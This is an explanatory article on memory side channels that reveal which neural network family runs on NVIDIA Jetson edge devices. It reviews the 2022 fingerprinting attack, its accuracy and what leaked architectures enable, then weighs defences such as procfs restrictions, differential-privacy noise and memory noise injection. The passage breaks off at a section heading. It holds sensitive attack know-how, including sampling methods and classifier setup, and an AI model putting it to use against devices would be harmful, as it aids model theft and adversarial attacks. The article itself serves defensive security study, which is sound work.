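# Defending edge AI inference against memory-based side channels

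## How memory use reveals which network is running

A side channel reveals information about a computation through effects such as its running time, power draw or memory use, rather than through its output. Researchers have studied side channels longest in cryptographic hardware, where the secret is a short key. Neural networks leak information in much the same way, but their secrets are larger. In *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey of the field, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) sort these secrets into the network's architecture, meaning the number and type of its layers and the connections between them; its parameters, the numerical weights learned in training; and its users' inputs. An attacker who monitors how much memory a device is using is normally trying to learn the architecture.

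Inference means running a trained network on new data, such as a frame from a camera. Much of it happens on edge devices, the small computers inside cameras, drones, vehicles and sensors that process data where they collect it. An owner may install programs from several suppliers on one device, and one of those programs may be hostile.

The Jetson Nano is NVIDIA's entry-level computer of this kind. According to NVIDIA's *Jetson Nano* product page, it has four ARM Cortex-A57 processor cores, a 128-core Maxwell-generation GPU (the graphics processor, which does most of a network's arithmetic), and 4 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 25.6 GB per second. Its peak speed is 472 billion floating-point operations per second, according to a second NVIDIA table. The operating system, the network, the deep-learning software around it and anything else the device runs must share the 4 GB. Any defence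 that uses memory or bandwidth competes with the network for them.

In a desktop computer or a server the GPU usually has memory of its own, and a network's weights sit there, outside the figure that the operating system reports for main memory. Jetson boards work differently. The CPU and the integrated GPU share one physical memory, as NVIDIA's *CUDA for Tegra*, a guide for programmers, explains. This is unified memory, and because of it the system's memory total includes everything the GPU holds. The Linux file `/proc/meminfo` on these boards even has a separate line, `NvMapMemUsed`, for the GPU's share. (The same guide also uses "unified memory" in a narrower sense, for a type of allocation that a program can address from both processors. Much of the research literature means that type when it uses the term.)

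Reading the total memory in use requires no special privileges. NVIDIA ships its Jetson boards with tegrastats, a command-line tool that runs from an ordinary account. It prints this total in megabytes, along with the load on each CPU core and the GPU, at an interval the user chooses.

### Why the curve differs from one family to another

A program that classifies an image loads the image, loads the network and its weights, and passes the image through the network's layers to produce a label. Total memory use starts at the amount the operating system and other programs already occupy. It rises as the program reads the weights and places them where the GPU can use them. While the layers run, the program also needs memory for their intermediate results. When the program exits, total memory use falls back.

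The rise in total memory use depends largely on the number of weights. VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 138 million weights, which take up about 550 MB at four bytes each. SqueezeNet, designed for small devices, has about 1.2 million, which take up about 5 MB. Other researchers had earlier measured the total memory that networks use when running and found that it increases linearly with the memory their parameters take up.

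The order of memory requests also helps reveal which network is running. A network's design fixes the order in which its layers run, so its memory requests come in the same order on every run, even if the speed varies. Networks in the same architecture family share a design and repeat the same kinds of block, but a different number of times. ResNet18 and ResNet50 therefore tend to produce memory-use curves of similar shape but different length. CPU and GPU load are less regular because the operating system may move a process between cores, and many hardware and software details affect when an instruction runs.

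### The attack of 2022

Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues (2022) first turned these observations into an attack in *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices*, a paper for the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy. They tried to identify a running network's architecture family from tegrastats readings alone, which they call architecture fingerprinting. The attacker records a trace, a series of readings taken at short intervals while the unknown network runs, and matches it to labelled examples collected beforehand.

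The threat model, meaning what the attacker can do and knows, requires little access but makes assumptions about the victim that favour the attacker. The attacker has a user-level login or a malicious application on the device, and needs neither administrator rights nor physical contact. The attacker also knows which model of device the victim uses, and buys one to practise on. The victim's device is assumed to run only one network at a time, with no other program in the background. The network is also assumed to belong to one of a fixed list of well-known families, so the attacker's task is to pick the right one from the list.

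Patwari and colleagues wrote a small classification program in PyTorch, a deep-learning framework, and ran it on their Jetson Nano with pretrained networks from eight families: VGG, ResNet, SqueezeNet, DenseNet, ShuffleNet, Inception, MobileNet and AlexNet. They recorded 400 runs for each family, 3,200 in all, and kept a fifth of them for testing. They set tegrastats to take a reading every millisecond, but got one about every 1.6 ms.

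A second test set of 500 traces contained only networks missing from the training data (unseen variants), rather than networks included in it (known variants). For example, the attacker's classifier was trained on ResNet18, ResNet50 and ResNet152, and had to classify ResNet34 and ResNet101 as ResNets. The distinction matters when judging a defence because a company that adapts a standard design to its own needs presents the attacker with an unseen variant. The test on unseen variants covers five families because the other three (Inception, MobileNet and AlexNet) had no further members readily available.

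Before classification, each trace went through two steps of preparation. Programs differ in how long they run, and the classifier needs series of equal length, so the researchers cut out the middle 8 seconds, about 5,000 readings. They then rescaled each trace to the range from 0 to 1. This is min-max scaling, and for a reading *x* it computes

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the lowest and highest readings in the trace. The purpose was to remove the memory that the operating system occupies, which differs from one device to the next, and to leave the outline of the curve.

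Under this formula, a constant block of padding uses up scarce memory without hindering the attacker. Suppose a trace runs from 900 to 1,400 MB, so a reading of 1,150 MB becomes 0.5. If the defender permanently occupies another 300 MB, the trace runs from 1,200 to 1,700 MB, and the same moment reads 1,450 MB, which still scales to 0.5. Changing memory use during the run does alter the scaled values. One brief spike to 1,900 MB in the original trace would turn the same 1,150 MB into 0.25 and press the rest of the curve into the lower half of the scale, at least until the attacker learns to discard spikes.

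Patwari and colleagues explain their success by pointing to the link between the number of weights and the total memory used, but their procedure scales each trace, which removes the absolute amount before the classifier receives it. The classifier must therefore rely mostly on the trace's outline, which consists of the timing of the steps and their relative heights. This suggests that making a small network look as large as a big one would not be enough to disguise it.

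The classifier is a standard time-series forest. It computes simple statistics, such as the average and slope, for many stretches of a trace, and 200 decision trees use them to vote on the network's family. With several kinds of reading (memory, GPU load, CPU load), the software trains one forest for each and combines their votes. An attacker needs no special skill for this step, because a free software library includes the method and Patwari and colleagues used its default settings.

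### How accurate it was

With memory, GPU and CPU readings together, the attack identified the right family for 99% of known variants and 87.2% of unseen ones. Random guessing among eight equally common families would be right 12.5% of the time. Memory readings alone gave 98.3% on known variants. Memory combined with CPU load gave the best result on unseen variants, 89.8%.

The classifier's accuracy levelled off with observation windows of 7 to 8 seconds and fell markedly with windows shorter than 3 seconds. At 1.5 seconds, the classifier still recognised large networks such as VGG and AlexNet, but it mistook most ResNets for DenseNets and confused the small networks with one another.

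Patwari and colleagues repeated the work on two stronger boards with 8 GB of memory, the Jetson Xavier NX and the Jetson TX2. They collected new traces and trained new classifiers for each board, using a shorter window of 4.5 seconds because the networks ran faster. Accuracy on known variants stayed between 98% and 99%. On unseen variants, with all readings in use, it was 79.8% on the Xavier NX and 95.6% on the TX2. The same procedure therefore works on other boards, but the attacker has to collect traces and train classifiers again for each type of device. The attack also worked on the Nano with TensorFlow in place of PyTorch, reaching 99.1% accuracy on known variants from a shorter list of four families.

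Changing the networks reduced the classifier's accuracy more. In one test the researchers replaced the last layer of each network so that it sorted small images into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 collection) instead of the original thousand, and kept the classifier they had trained on the unmodified networks. Accuracy fell to 71.7% on known variants and 82.4% on unseen ones, and the classifier recognised none of the AlexNets among the known variants. The result is limited because it assumes a static attacker, who uses a classifier trained on undefended traces and does not adjust it. An attacker who guessed that the victim had retrained a network for ten classes could collect traces of such networks and retrain the classifier.

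These figures come from favourable conditions. The board ran in its performance mode, with clocks locked at their maximum, and nothing competed with the network for memory. Accuracy fell when a memory-intensive encryption program ran alongside it. The classifier could choose only among eight known families, so it would have assigned even an entirely new design to one of them. Patwari and colleagues leave an open-world test, in which the running network may belong to no known family, for future work. They also recorded a complete run of a program each time, from launch to exit. A camera that loads its network at start-up and keeps it in memory for weeks produces that curve only once, and the experiments do not show how much the flatter trace of continuous operation would reveal.

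The 99% and 87.2% figures were measured near the attacker's best case. Defenders can use them as baselines for testing any claim to have stopped the attack on the same device, since a defence has to bring them down towards 12.5%. They do not predict how often an attacker would succeed against a busy device in the field.

### What a leaked architecture is worth

A company that designs its own network has an obvious reason to keep the design secret. Many edge devices run a standard network whose family is not a trade secret, but an attacker who identifies it can mount further attacks more easily. In *Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2022) call the architecture the most valuable target in a network because an attacker who has it can go on to infer the parameters and the training settings.

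Before the memory attack, *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed fingerprinting a network and using the result to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. An attacker who cannot inspect the victim's network builds these inputs on substitute networks and hopes they also work on the victim's. They transfer better when the substitutes belong to the same family as the victim's network.

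Patwari and colleagues measured how much more effective an attack is when the substitute networks come from the victim's family. Their victim, a DenseNet121 trained on CIFAR-10, classified about 83% of unaltered images correctly. They used DeepFool, a method that looks for a small change that will make a network misclassify an image, on 6,000 images at a time with different sets of substitutes. When the substitutes were DenseNets, the victim's accuracy fell to 28%. With substitutes from a wrong family or a mixture of families, it fell only to between 51% and 64%.

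Knowing the family therefore roughly doubled the loss of accuracy. This estimate comes from a single victim, and the DenseNet set included the victim's own architecture, DenseNet121. Including it is fair, since an attacker who knows the family can download all its common members, but the result probably overstates the damage to a victim running an unusual variant. Two of the mixed sets also contained a DenseNet, which in one set was DenseNet121 itself, and they left the victim's accuracy at 52% to 54%. A defender who cannot hide the family completely may still benefit from leaving the attacker unsure which of several it is.

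Knowing the architecture can also help an attacker steal the network's weights, which is more serious. *BarraCUDA* (2023) describes an attack that recovers the weights and biases of networks on the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano from electromagnetic emissions. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the attacker needs physical access, control over the inputs, and prior knowledge of the architecture. Recording the roughly 15 million traces took ten days. A memory fingerprint could narrow the architecture down to a family in seconds, though it would not show which member of the family is running.

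That last limit separates fingerprinting from full architecture extraction, in which the attacker reconstructs the network's layers. Fingerprinting selects from a list and cannot describe a design that is absent from it. Extraction needs no such list but requires much finer observations. Wang and colleagues reconstructed the sequence of layers with 95% accuracy for almost all of their test networks by following how pages of memory moved between a CPU and a GPU with separate memories. They use "unified memory" in the narrower sense. On a Jetson Nano, both processors use the same memory chips, so the result does not carry over directly. The survey by Mohammadi and colleagues also describes Cache Telepathy, an attack that reduced the number of possible architectures for VGG16 from 5.4 × 10¹² to 16 by monitoring the processor's cache, the small, fast memory between the processor and main memory.

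A defence against one of these attacks may not help against the other. Blurring the boundaries between layers would make extraction harder, but it could leave the broad outline of the memory curve intact, which is all that fingerprinting needs.

### Hiding memory does not by itself stop the attack

Hiding the memory total would still leave an attacker able to identify most known variants from GPU or CPU load. Patwari and colleagues trained classifiers on each kind of reading separately, a procedure known as feature ablation. On the Nano, classifiers identified 94.2% of known variants from GPU load alone and 89.2% from CPU load alone. Losing the memory readings but keeping the GPU load therefore lowers the attacker's accuracy by about five percentage points.

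Results for the other two boards allow a closer comparison, because the researchers give the accuracy for every combination on both sets of networks.

| Readings available to the attacker | Nano, known variants | Xavier NX, known | Xavier NX, unseen | TX2, known | TX2, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, GPU and CPU load | 99% | 98.5% | 79.8% | 98.9% | 95.6% |
| Memory alone | 98.3% | 98.6% | 76.8% | 99.7% | 88.8% |
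| GPU load alone | 94.2% | 94.5% | 79.0% | 97.5% | 60.6% |
| CPU load alone | 89.2% | 83.2% | 65.2% | 90.8% | 89.6% |
| GPU and CPU load, no memory | not stated | 94.7% | 77.2% | 97.1% | 82.0% |

Without memory data, an attacker who has every other measurement scores 3.8 points lower on known variants on the Xavier NX and 1.8 points lower on the TX2. These drops are too small to count as protection. On unseen variants, the drop is 13.6 points on the TX2 but only 2.6 on the Xavier NX. Patwari and colleagues conclude from the Nano that memory is the critical feature for recognising unseen variants, since every combination without it did considerably worse there. Their figures for the other boards support this less firmly, because GPU load alone slightly outperformed memory alone on the Xavier NX, as did CPU load alone on the TX2.

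Memory and load readings also make up for each other's weaknesses. On the Nano, the memory curves of unseen DenseNets resembled those of Inception, and a classifier using memory alone mostly misclassified them as AlexNet or Inception. Adding CPU load helped to tell them apart. On the Xavier NX, the DenseNets' memory curves resembled those of ResNets. Adding GPU load resolved the confusion and raised accuracy on unseen variants from 76.8% to 86.6%. A defence that makes the memory curves of two families alike may therefore fail against an attacker who also reads CPU or GPU load.

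GPU and CPU load are less repeatable than memory use even on a quiet device, and they may lose more of their value to a classifier on a busy one. The researchers did not repeat the ablation with other programs running. Until someone measures this, a claim that a defence works should include a test against a classifier that has all three readings, not just memory.

### Three ways to read memory

Reported memory totals are the easiest memory signal for an attacker to use, but there are others. A hostile program can detect contention, which is the slowing of one program because another is using the same memory bus, cache or GPU. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) detects it by timing the attacker's own memory accesses. In *Memory DisOrder*, Siddens, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) instead count how often the processor reorders memory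 accesses, which requires two threads but no clock. Their tests included the CPU of the Jetson Orin Nano. Newer hardware creates more openings. For example, the attack in *PAGE404* (2026) identified the architecture of a large language model through a mechanism that moves memory pages between CPU and GPU.

Access patterns, the order in which a network accesses its data, are more detailed and usually harder to obtain. An attacker can infer them from the cache. The *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (2019) also describes recording them with a probe on the memory bus. An attacker with physical access does not need the memory signal. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues distinguished 15 architectures on a Jetson Nano by the GPU's electromagnetic radiation.

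The table matches each memory signal to the type of countermeasure that addresses it. A countermeasure for one signal generally does not address the others. For instance, removing tegrastats does not stop a program from timing its own memory accesses.

| Memory signal | What the attacker observes | Access needed | Type of countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported totals | Memory in use over time, as in the attack of Patwari and colleagues | A user account or an installed program, without administrator rights | Restrict or blur the readings; inject memory noise; keep memory use constant |
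| Contention | Delays or reorderings in the attacker's own memory operations, as in the work of Siddens and colleagues | A program that runs on the device at the same time as the network | Isolate co-running workloads; divide cache, memory bandwidth and GPU between them |
| Access patterns, through the cache | Which parts of the cache the network has used, as in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* | A program that shares a cache with the network and, for some methods, software libraries as well | Change the compiled network; partition the cache |
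| Access patterns, on the memory bus | Addresses and traffic between processor and memory, as in the *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* | Physical access to the board | Make the order of accesses independent of the architecture; protect the hardware physically |

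## Restricting and blurring the memory readings

The least demanding defence is to stop unprivileged programs from reading the memory figures. To counter their own attack, Patwari and colleagues suggest disabling tegrastats, letting only administrators run it, or installing a monitor that checks all running processes and terminates suspicious uses of the tool. They tested none of these measures. All of them need almost no memory and leave the network unchanged, which makes them attractive on a 4 GB board.

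tegrastats already treats administrators differently. When an administrator runs it, it adds the clock frequencies of the GPU and the memory controller, which ordinary users do not get. Moving memory use and processor load to the restricted list would extend a distinction that NVIDIA already makes. The weakness of the proposal is that tegrastats only collects and formats numbers, and a program can get most of them elsewhere.

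### Where the readings come from

Linux provides much of its internal state as text files in procfs, a directory tree under `/proc`. The kernel generates each file when a program reads it. `/proc/meminfo` contains the memory figures, and `/proc/stat` contains the time each processor core has spent working and idle. According to Patwari and colleagues, tegrastats estimates CPU load from `/proc/stat`. Every account on a standard Linux installation can read both files, so an attacker who cannot run tegrastats can get the same curve with a short loop that reads `/proc/meminfo` every millisecond.

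| Interface | What an ordinary program learns from it | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| tegrastats | Memory in use, CPU load and GPU load | File permissions on the tool, which leave its sources open |
| `/proc/meminfo` | Total, free and cached memory | File permissions or an access-control rule |
| `/proc/vmstat`, `/proc/zoneinfo` | Number of free memory pages | The same, for each file |
| `sysinfo`, a system call | Total and free memory | A system-call filter |
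| `cudaMemGetInfo`, a CUDA function | Memory still free for the GPU | Denying the program access to the GPU |
| `/proc/stat` | Working and idle time of each core | File permissions or an access-control rule |
| GPU load file under `/sys` | How busy the GPU is | File permissions or an access-control rule |

Two of these routes involve no file an administrator could lock. `sysinfo` is a system call, a direct request from a program to the kernel, and needs no privileges. `cudaMemGetInfo` returns the amount of memory a CUDA program can still allocate. On a board with unified memory, this amount changes whenever another program takes or releases memory. A hostile program that the owner installed to do image processing has a legitimate reason to use the GPU, so the owner cannot easily block its access to this function.

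The alternative routes do not reproduce the tegrastats curve exactly, mainly because they treat cached files differently. An attacker would therefore have to collect the training traces through the same route used in the attack. This is a small obstacle because the attack already requires a practice board and a few thousand recorded runs.

### What the usual Linux restrictions hide

An administrator can remove ordinary users' permission to read `/proc/meminfo`, `/proc/stat` and the related files. The change lasts only until the next restart, so a start-up script has to repeat it. `free` and `top` also stop working for those users, as do scripts that check available memory before starting a job. A monitoring service that runs as administrator still works, but it reopens the leak if it passes its readings on to ordinary accounts.

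The procfs option `hidepid` does not stop the 2022 attack, which uses only system-wide memory totals. It hides the directories that describe other users' processes, including how much memory each process holds, but leaves the system-wide totals readable. Patwari and colleagues chose these totals partly because many systems already deny unauthorised users the figures for individual processes.

Phone makers have been through the same sequence. In 2009 Zhang and Wang, in *Peeping Tom in the Neighborhood*, inferred another user's keystrokes from stack information that procfs disclosed about a process. Google began to restrict procfs in Android 6. Spreitzer, Kirchengast and Gruss (2018) then built *ProcHarvester*, a tool that launches apps automatically, samples procfs and lists the entries that identify them. On Android 7 they could still identify with 96% accuracy which of 100 apps had started.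 They note in their abstract that earlier researchers had exploited global statistics after Google closed off the process-specific ones. Apple's iOS gives apps no procfs, but attackers obtained global memory and network statistics from the system's programming interfaces. Patwari and colleagues took their idea from that attack.

A container packages a program with its own view of the file system, but by default a program in a Docker container that reads `/proc/meminfo` still sees the memory totals of the whole machine. An add-on called LXCFS can replace the file with figures for the container alone, but the `sysinfo` system call still returns the machine's totals unless the container software intercepts it.

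Mandatory access control is finer-grained because the administrator writes rules for individual programs, and the kernel enforces them whichever account runs the program. A rule can deny an untrusted program all the files while the owner's monitoring software keeps its access. AppArmor and SELinux are the common implementations, and the board's kernel must include one of them. The rules do not cover `sysinfo`, so the administrator also needs a system-call filter.

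The sandbox Syd shows that such filtering is practical but can break some programs. *Mitigations for page cache attacks* (alip, 2026) explains that Syd blocks two system calls, `mincore` and `cachestat`, because attackers can use them to learn which parts of files are in memory. Most programs work without `mincore`, but Syd's developers added an option to allow it because direct rendering in Firefox-based browsers may need it. An owner who filters `sysinfo` on a Jetson should expect to make similar exceptions, since some programs use the memory figures to size their buffers. Total memory is constant and reveals nothing about the network, so a filter that can rewrite answers could report that figure and withhold only the ones that change.

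The Nano's age limits the ways its owner can restrict these files. Patwari and colleagues used JetPack 4.5, a version of NVIDIA's software package for Jetson boards, with a system based on Ubuntu 18.04. JetPack 4 is the last series that supports the original Nano, and it uses the Linux 4.9 kernel. Linux 5.8 introduced a procfs option, `subset=pid`, that hides the system-wide files from a sandboxed program in one step. Without this option, a Nano owner has to lock the files one by one or maintain a modified kernel.

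### Catching the attacker in the act

A monitor that looks for tegrastats could check the tool's sampling interval, which is 1,000 milliseconds by default and 1 millisecond in the attack. Few administrators need a thousand readings a second, so the monitor could block only fast use. It would also have a few seconds to react, since very short traces are of little use to the attacker.

However, an attacker who reads the kernel's files directly never starts tegrastats, so the monitor has no suspicious process to find. The owner could instead log each time a program opens `/proc/meminfo`, but a program can open the file once and reread it thousands of times, leaving a single log entry that looks like a routine memory check. The log would also miss calls to `sysinfo`, which open no file. Recording every read and every system call would catch both methods, but it would take processor time that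 the network needs, and nobody has measured how much on a Jetson.

Monitoring is therefore more useful for detecting a careless attacker than for preventing the attack. Restricting tegrastats alone is similarly limited, because it stops only someone who runs the published attack unchanged.

### Precedents for closing a measuring instrument

Manufacturers have restricted access to useful measurements before. Processors, including GPUs, have hardware performance counters, which count events such as completed instructions and cache accesses so that programmers can find out why their code is slow. In 2018 Naghibijouybari and colleagues showed that a spy program sharing a GPU with a neural network could infer the network's architecture from the GPU's counters, which it read through CUPTI, NVIDIA's profiling interface. Since 2019 NVIDIA's drivers for desktop and server GPUs have let only administrators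 read the counters by default. Patwari and colleagues compare their proposal to disabling such counters on Android devices.

Manufacturers sometimes disagree about whether performance counters are dangerous. *Protecting Confidential Virtual Machines from Hardware Performance Counter Side Channels*, by Lou, Chen and colleagues, concerns cloud servers whose operator should not be able to see into a customer's encrypted virtual machine. Intel changed its hardware to keep the operator from reading the counters, while AMD held that they reveal only trivial information about the programs inside and did not block them. Lou and colleagues tested AMD's position by recording counters while a virtual machine ran 30 networks from PyTorch's library, 1,000 times each. Their attack reconstructed the networks' sequence of layers with 90.5% accuracy.

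In the same cloud setting, Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues point out in *TEEcorrelate* that honest operators use the counters to distribute resources and detect malicious software, so closing them would hinder that work. They propose instead to weaken the correlation between the real and reported counts, so that the counters stay useful for these purposes but lose the fine detail an attacker needs. Memory readings on an edge device involve the same trade-off, because an owner who cannot see how close a 4 GB board is to running out of memory may lose more to crashes than to fingerprinting.

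### Rounding, slowing and adding noise

The simplest way to blur the readings is to make them coarser. If the kernel rounded memory use to the nearest 64 MB and updated the figure once a second, an 8-second trace would hold 8 values instead of 5,000, and an administrator using tegrastats at its default interval would notice little. Patwari and colleagues sampled as fast as they could because earlier work on recognising applications and websites had found that accuracy rises with the sampling rate. Nobody has tested how much a slower rate would reduce their classifier's accuracy. Loading VGG16's 550 MB of weights would still raise the reading by eight or nine steps of 64 MB, and a retrained classifier could learn to recognise that pattern.

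With random noise, a defender can state more exactly what the attacker can still learn. In *Mitigating storage side channels using statistical privacy mechanisms*, Xiao, Reiter and Zhang (2015) add noise to the values in the kernel data structures from which the kernel generates procfs. If the kernel added noise only to the text of one file, an attacker could read the true value through another. The kernel can avoid this by storing one noisy value and using it for every unprivileged answer, including `sysinfo` and the CUDA function. The parts of the kernel that allocate memory continue to use the exact value.

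Noise can also produce impossible readings, such as more free memory than the board has, which may cause programs that rely on procfs to fail. Xiao and colleagues therefore correct the noisy values so that they satisfy certain rules, known as invariants. For instance, free memory must lie between zero and the total, and the time a core has spent working can never decrease. These corrections do not weaken privacy as long as the kernel computes them from the noisy values alone, because an attacker could have made the same corrections.

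### What the privacy guarantee means

The noise follows differential privacy, a standard that originally protected individuals in statistical databases. In that setting, adding or changing one person's entry may alter the probability of any published result by only a small factor. A memory trace contains no individuals, so Xiao and colleagues used a more general version, which Zhang, Hamm and colleagues, in *Statistical Privacy for Streaming Traffic*, restate as follows. Let x and x′ be two true traces, d(x, x′) a measure of the distance between them, and A the random procedure that turns a true trace into a reported one. Then for every set Z of possible reported traces,

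P(A(x) ∈ Z) ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) × P(A(x′) ∈ Z).

The number ε sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values giving stronger protection. Traces that are close together become nearly impossible to tell apart, while distant ones may remain distinguishable. The protection for any two traces x and x′ depends on the exponent ε · d(x, x′), often called the privacy budget that the readings use up.

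The exponent limits how accurate fingerprinting can be. If eight families are equally common and the exponent between any two of their traces is at most η, no classifier can be right more often than e^η / (e^η + 7). With η = 0.1 the limit is 13.6%, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing. With η = 1 it is 28%. With η = 10 it exceeds 99.9%, and the guarantee is no longer useful. The limit holds whatever method the attacker uses and however much they know about the defence, so retraining cannot get around it, which no experiment with a particular classifier could establish.

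### How 5,000 readings use up the budget

Suppose an 8-second trace contains 5,000 readings. Two networks produce identical readings for the first 1,000, and then one uses 10 MB more memory than the other until the end. The defender wants an exponent of at most 1.

The obvious approach, adding fresh Laplace noise to every reading, would require noise averaging 40,000 MB, ten times the memory of the board. The Laplace distribution is a peaked curve centred on zero, and its scale b equals the average size of the noise. One reading that differs by 10 MB adds 10/b to the exponent, so 4,000 such readings add 40,000/b. Keeping the total at 1 therefore requires b = 40,000 MB.

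A smaller b of 20 MB gives too little protection, even though it hides the 10 MB step on a plot, because the exponent is then 2,000. An attacker who averages the last 4,000 readings reduces the typical error from about 28 MB to less than half a megabyte, so the step is easy to see. The classifier of Patwari and colleagues already uses such averages, so it would remove much of this noise without any adjustment.

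The mechanism of Xiao and colleagues measures distance by changes in memory use rather than by its level:

d\*(x, x′) = Σ |(x[i] − x[i−1]) − (x′[i] − x′[i−1])|.

A step that lasts 4,000 readings now counts once. The distance between the two example traces is 10 MB instead of 40,000 MB, or 20 MB if the second network releases the extra memory before the trace ends. This suits memory fingerprinting because a memory curve is mostly a few steps with level stretches between them.

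To match this measure, the noise in one reading has to be connected to the noise in others. The kernel calculates the reported value x̃[i] from the true value x[i] and an earlier reading, G(i):

x̃[i] = x̃[G(i)] + (x[i] − x[G(i)]) + r_i.

To report reading i, the kernel takes the value it reported for an earlier reading, G(i), adds the true change since then, and adds new Laplace noise, r_i. For the first reading, G(i) is 0, where the true and reported values are both set to zero. For any other power of two, G(i) is half of i. Otherwise, G(i) is i minus the largest power of two that divides i. Reading 7 builds on reading 6, which builds on 4, then 2, then 1, so its error is the sum of five noise terms. Reading 5,000 contains 17 noise terms, and no reading in the trace contains more than 23. The new noise has scale 1/ε when i is a power of two and ⌊log₂ i⌋/ε otherwise, which is 12/ε near the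 end of the trace.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues proved that this procedure satisfies the guarantee for the distance d\* with 2ε in place of ε. (If the distance is instead the sum of the differences between individual readings, 4ε replaces ε.) In the example, 2ε × 10 MB has to equal 1, so ε is 0.05 per megabyte. Each piece of noise then has a scale of 20 MB at the powers of two and up to 240 MB elsewhere. The summed noise has a standard deviation of about 690 MB for the last reading and just over 1,000 MB for the noisiest one.

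This is a large improvement on 40,000 MB, but it is still an error of up to a quarter of the board's memory, and it protects a step of only 10 MB. The weights of VGG16 and SqueezeNet alone differ by about 545 MB. To keep the same 28% limit for families so far apart, a defender would need noise more than fifty times as large, and the published figures would have no relation to actual memory use. If the defender accepts errors of only about 100 MB, the exponent is 10 even for the 10 MB step, which leaves no useful guarantee.

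For a single trace, a simpler scheme would do about as well. If the kernel added independent noise to each change between readings, the error would build up gradually and reach about 1,000 MB at reading 5,000 for the same guarantee. Building on earlier readings becomes an advantage when the device stays on. A program sampling at the attack's rate collects 54 million readings in a day. By then the simple scheme would typically be off by around 100 GB, while the mechanism of Xiao and colleagues would be off by about 3.5 GB at worst. Both errors are too large for the readings to be useful on a 4 GB board, but the second grows very slowly, so a defender who accepts a weaker guarantee can keep the error tolerable for weeks.

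The distance d\* also grows with each run of the network, so recording two runs doubles the exponent, even before considering how best to average them. If the kernel gave each program its own independent noise, an attacker could also double the exponent by comparing readings from two programs. All unprivileged programs should therefore receive the same noisy series. A claim of differential privacy for memory readings means little unless it states ε, the unit of measurement, the distance, and the number of runs it covers.

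### How well the noise has worked

Xiao and colleagues report that they could configure their modified procfs to mitigate the side channels known at the time while keeping it useful for monitoring and diagnosis. Their work predates the memory attack on Jetson boards by seven years. They show that the modification is feasible in a Linux kernel, but not which setting would defeat a classifier of network architectures or whether the readings would still be useful at that setting.

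The closest evidence on retrained classifiers comes from encrypted video. Zhang and colleagues recorded the network traffic of 40 YouTube videos, 100 times each, and trained a convolutional neural network to identify the video from the sizes of successive bursts of data. It was right 94.4% of the time, against 2.5% for guessing. They applied the d\* mechanism to the traces and retrained the classifier on the noisy traces. With noise added every 0.05 seconds and ε at 5 × 10⁻⁶ or lower, its accuracy was no better than guessing.

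The formal guarantee cannot explain that success, because at this ε, measured per byte, the exponent is already 10 for two videos whose traffic differs by a distance of only 1 MB. The noise happened to be enough against this classifier, and a better one might do more. In practice, a defender of a Jetson board may still need much less noise than the worked example requires. But the defender would then be relying on experiments with retrained classifiers, and would give up the protection against unknown methods that made differential privacy attractive.

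The same experiments show that blurring a trace in time and adding noise can work against each other. When Zhang and colleagues added noise only every 2 seconds, at the same ε, the retrained network reached about 25%, or about 40% when it divided the traffic into finer intervals. They suspect that the shorter series received less noise in total. A defender who slows down the memory readings should therefore choose ε again for the new rate.

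They also tried a mechanism that converts the whole series into frequencies, keeps the ten lowest and adds noise to those. Classifiers trained on clean traces failed against it at every setting, but the retrained network fell to the level of guessing only when ε was 0.5 or lower. Testing only against a static attacker would therefore have made some settings look safe that an adapting attacker could defeat. A kernel could not use this mechanism for live readings anyway, because it has to answer each request before the rest of the series is available.

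Lou and colleagues tested the d\* mechanism and ordinary Laplace noise separately against three attacks, including the reconstruction of network layers described above. Both kinds of noise cut the attacks' accuracy from over 90% to about 2%. Programs took about 3% longer to run, and CPU use rose by about 7%. This overhead arises because a cloud customer cannot directly alter the counters that the operator reads, so the defence has to change them by executing extra instructions inside the virtual machine. The victim machine had 8 GB of memory and ran on a server processor, so these figures do not transfer to a Jetson Nano.

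An owner who controls an edge device's kernel can add noise directly to the reported memory figures instead of running extra work. Calculating the noise takes little time and needs RAM only for a handful of earlier values. The kernel would also have to blur CPU and GPU load. Like the access restrictions, this noise has no effect on an attacker who measures contention.

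## Injecting noise into memory use

Memory noise injection changes the memory use itself, not just the reported figures. A program on the device, the injector, allocates and frees memory it does not need, so that total use no longer depends only on the network. The injector can run from an ordinary account, whereas adding noise to the reported figures requires control of the kernel, which a company that installs its network on a customer's device may not have. tegrastats, `/proc/meminfo`, `sysinfo` and the CUDA function all return the noisy total, so the defender does not have to restrict each one separately. But the injector uses real memory on a board that has only 4 GB.

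### What makes the total move

When a program requests memory, the Linux kernel normally reserves only a range of addresses. It assigns physical memory one page at a time, usually 4 KB, when the program first writes to each page. Reserving addresses therefore doesn't raise the total memory in use. Neither does reading an untouched page, because the kernel maps it to a single shared page of zeros. To raise the total by 100 MB, an injector has to write at least one byte to each of about 25,600 pages.

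Lowering the total also takes care because `free`, the usual C function for releasing memory, often leaves the pages with the program for later use. The system calls `munmap` and `madvise` can return pages to the kernel at once. Compilers may also delete writes whose results the program never uses. Yan, Chang and colleagues, in *AdvProtego*, had to build dependencies into their dummy GPU reads and writes to prevent this.

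Allocation also takes time. If the kernel needs two microseconds to find, clear and hand over each page (an illustrative figure), allocating 100 MB takes about 50 ms. An attacker who gets a reading every 1.6 ms records some 30 readings in that time, so the dummy allocation shows up as a short ramp. The noise cannot jump by 100 MB between two readings, because that would require writing 62.5 GB per second, more than twice the board's peak memory bandwidth.

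An injector can lower total memory use only by releasing memory it already holds, because it cannot reduce what the network uses. To vary the total by 50 MB in either direction, it must therefore hold between 0 and 100 MB of its own.

### Other readings can expose the noise

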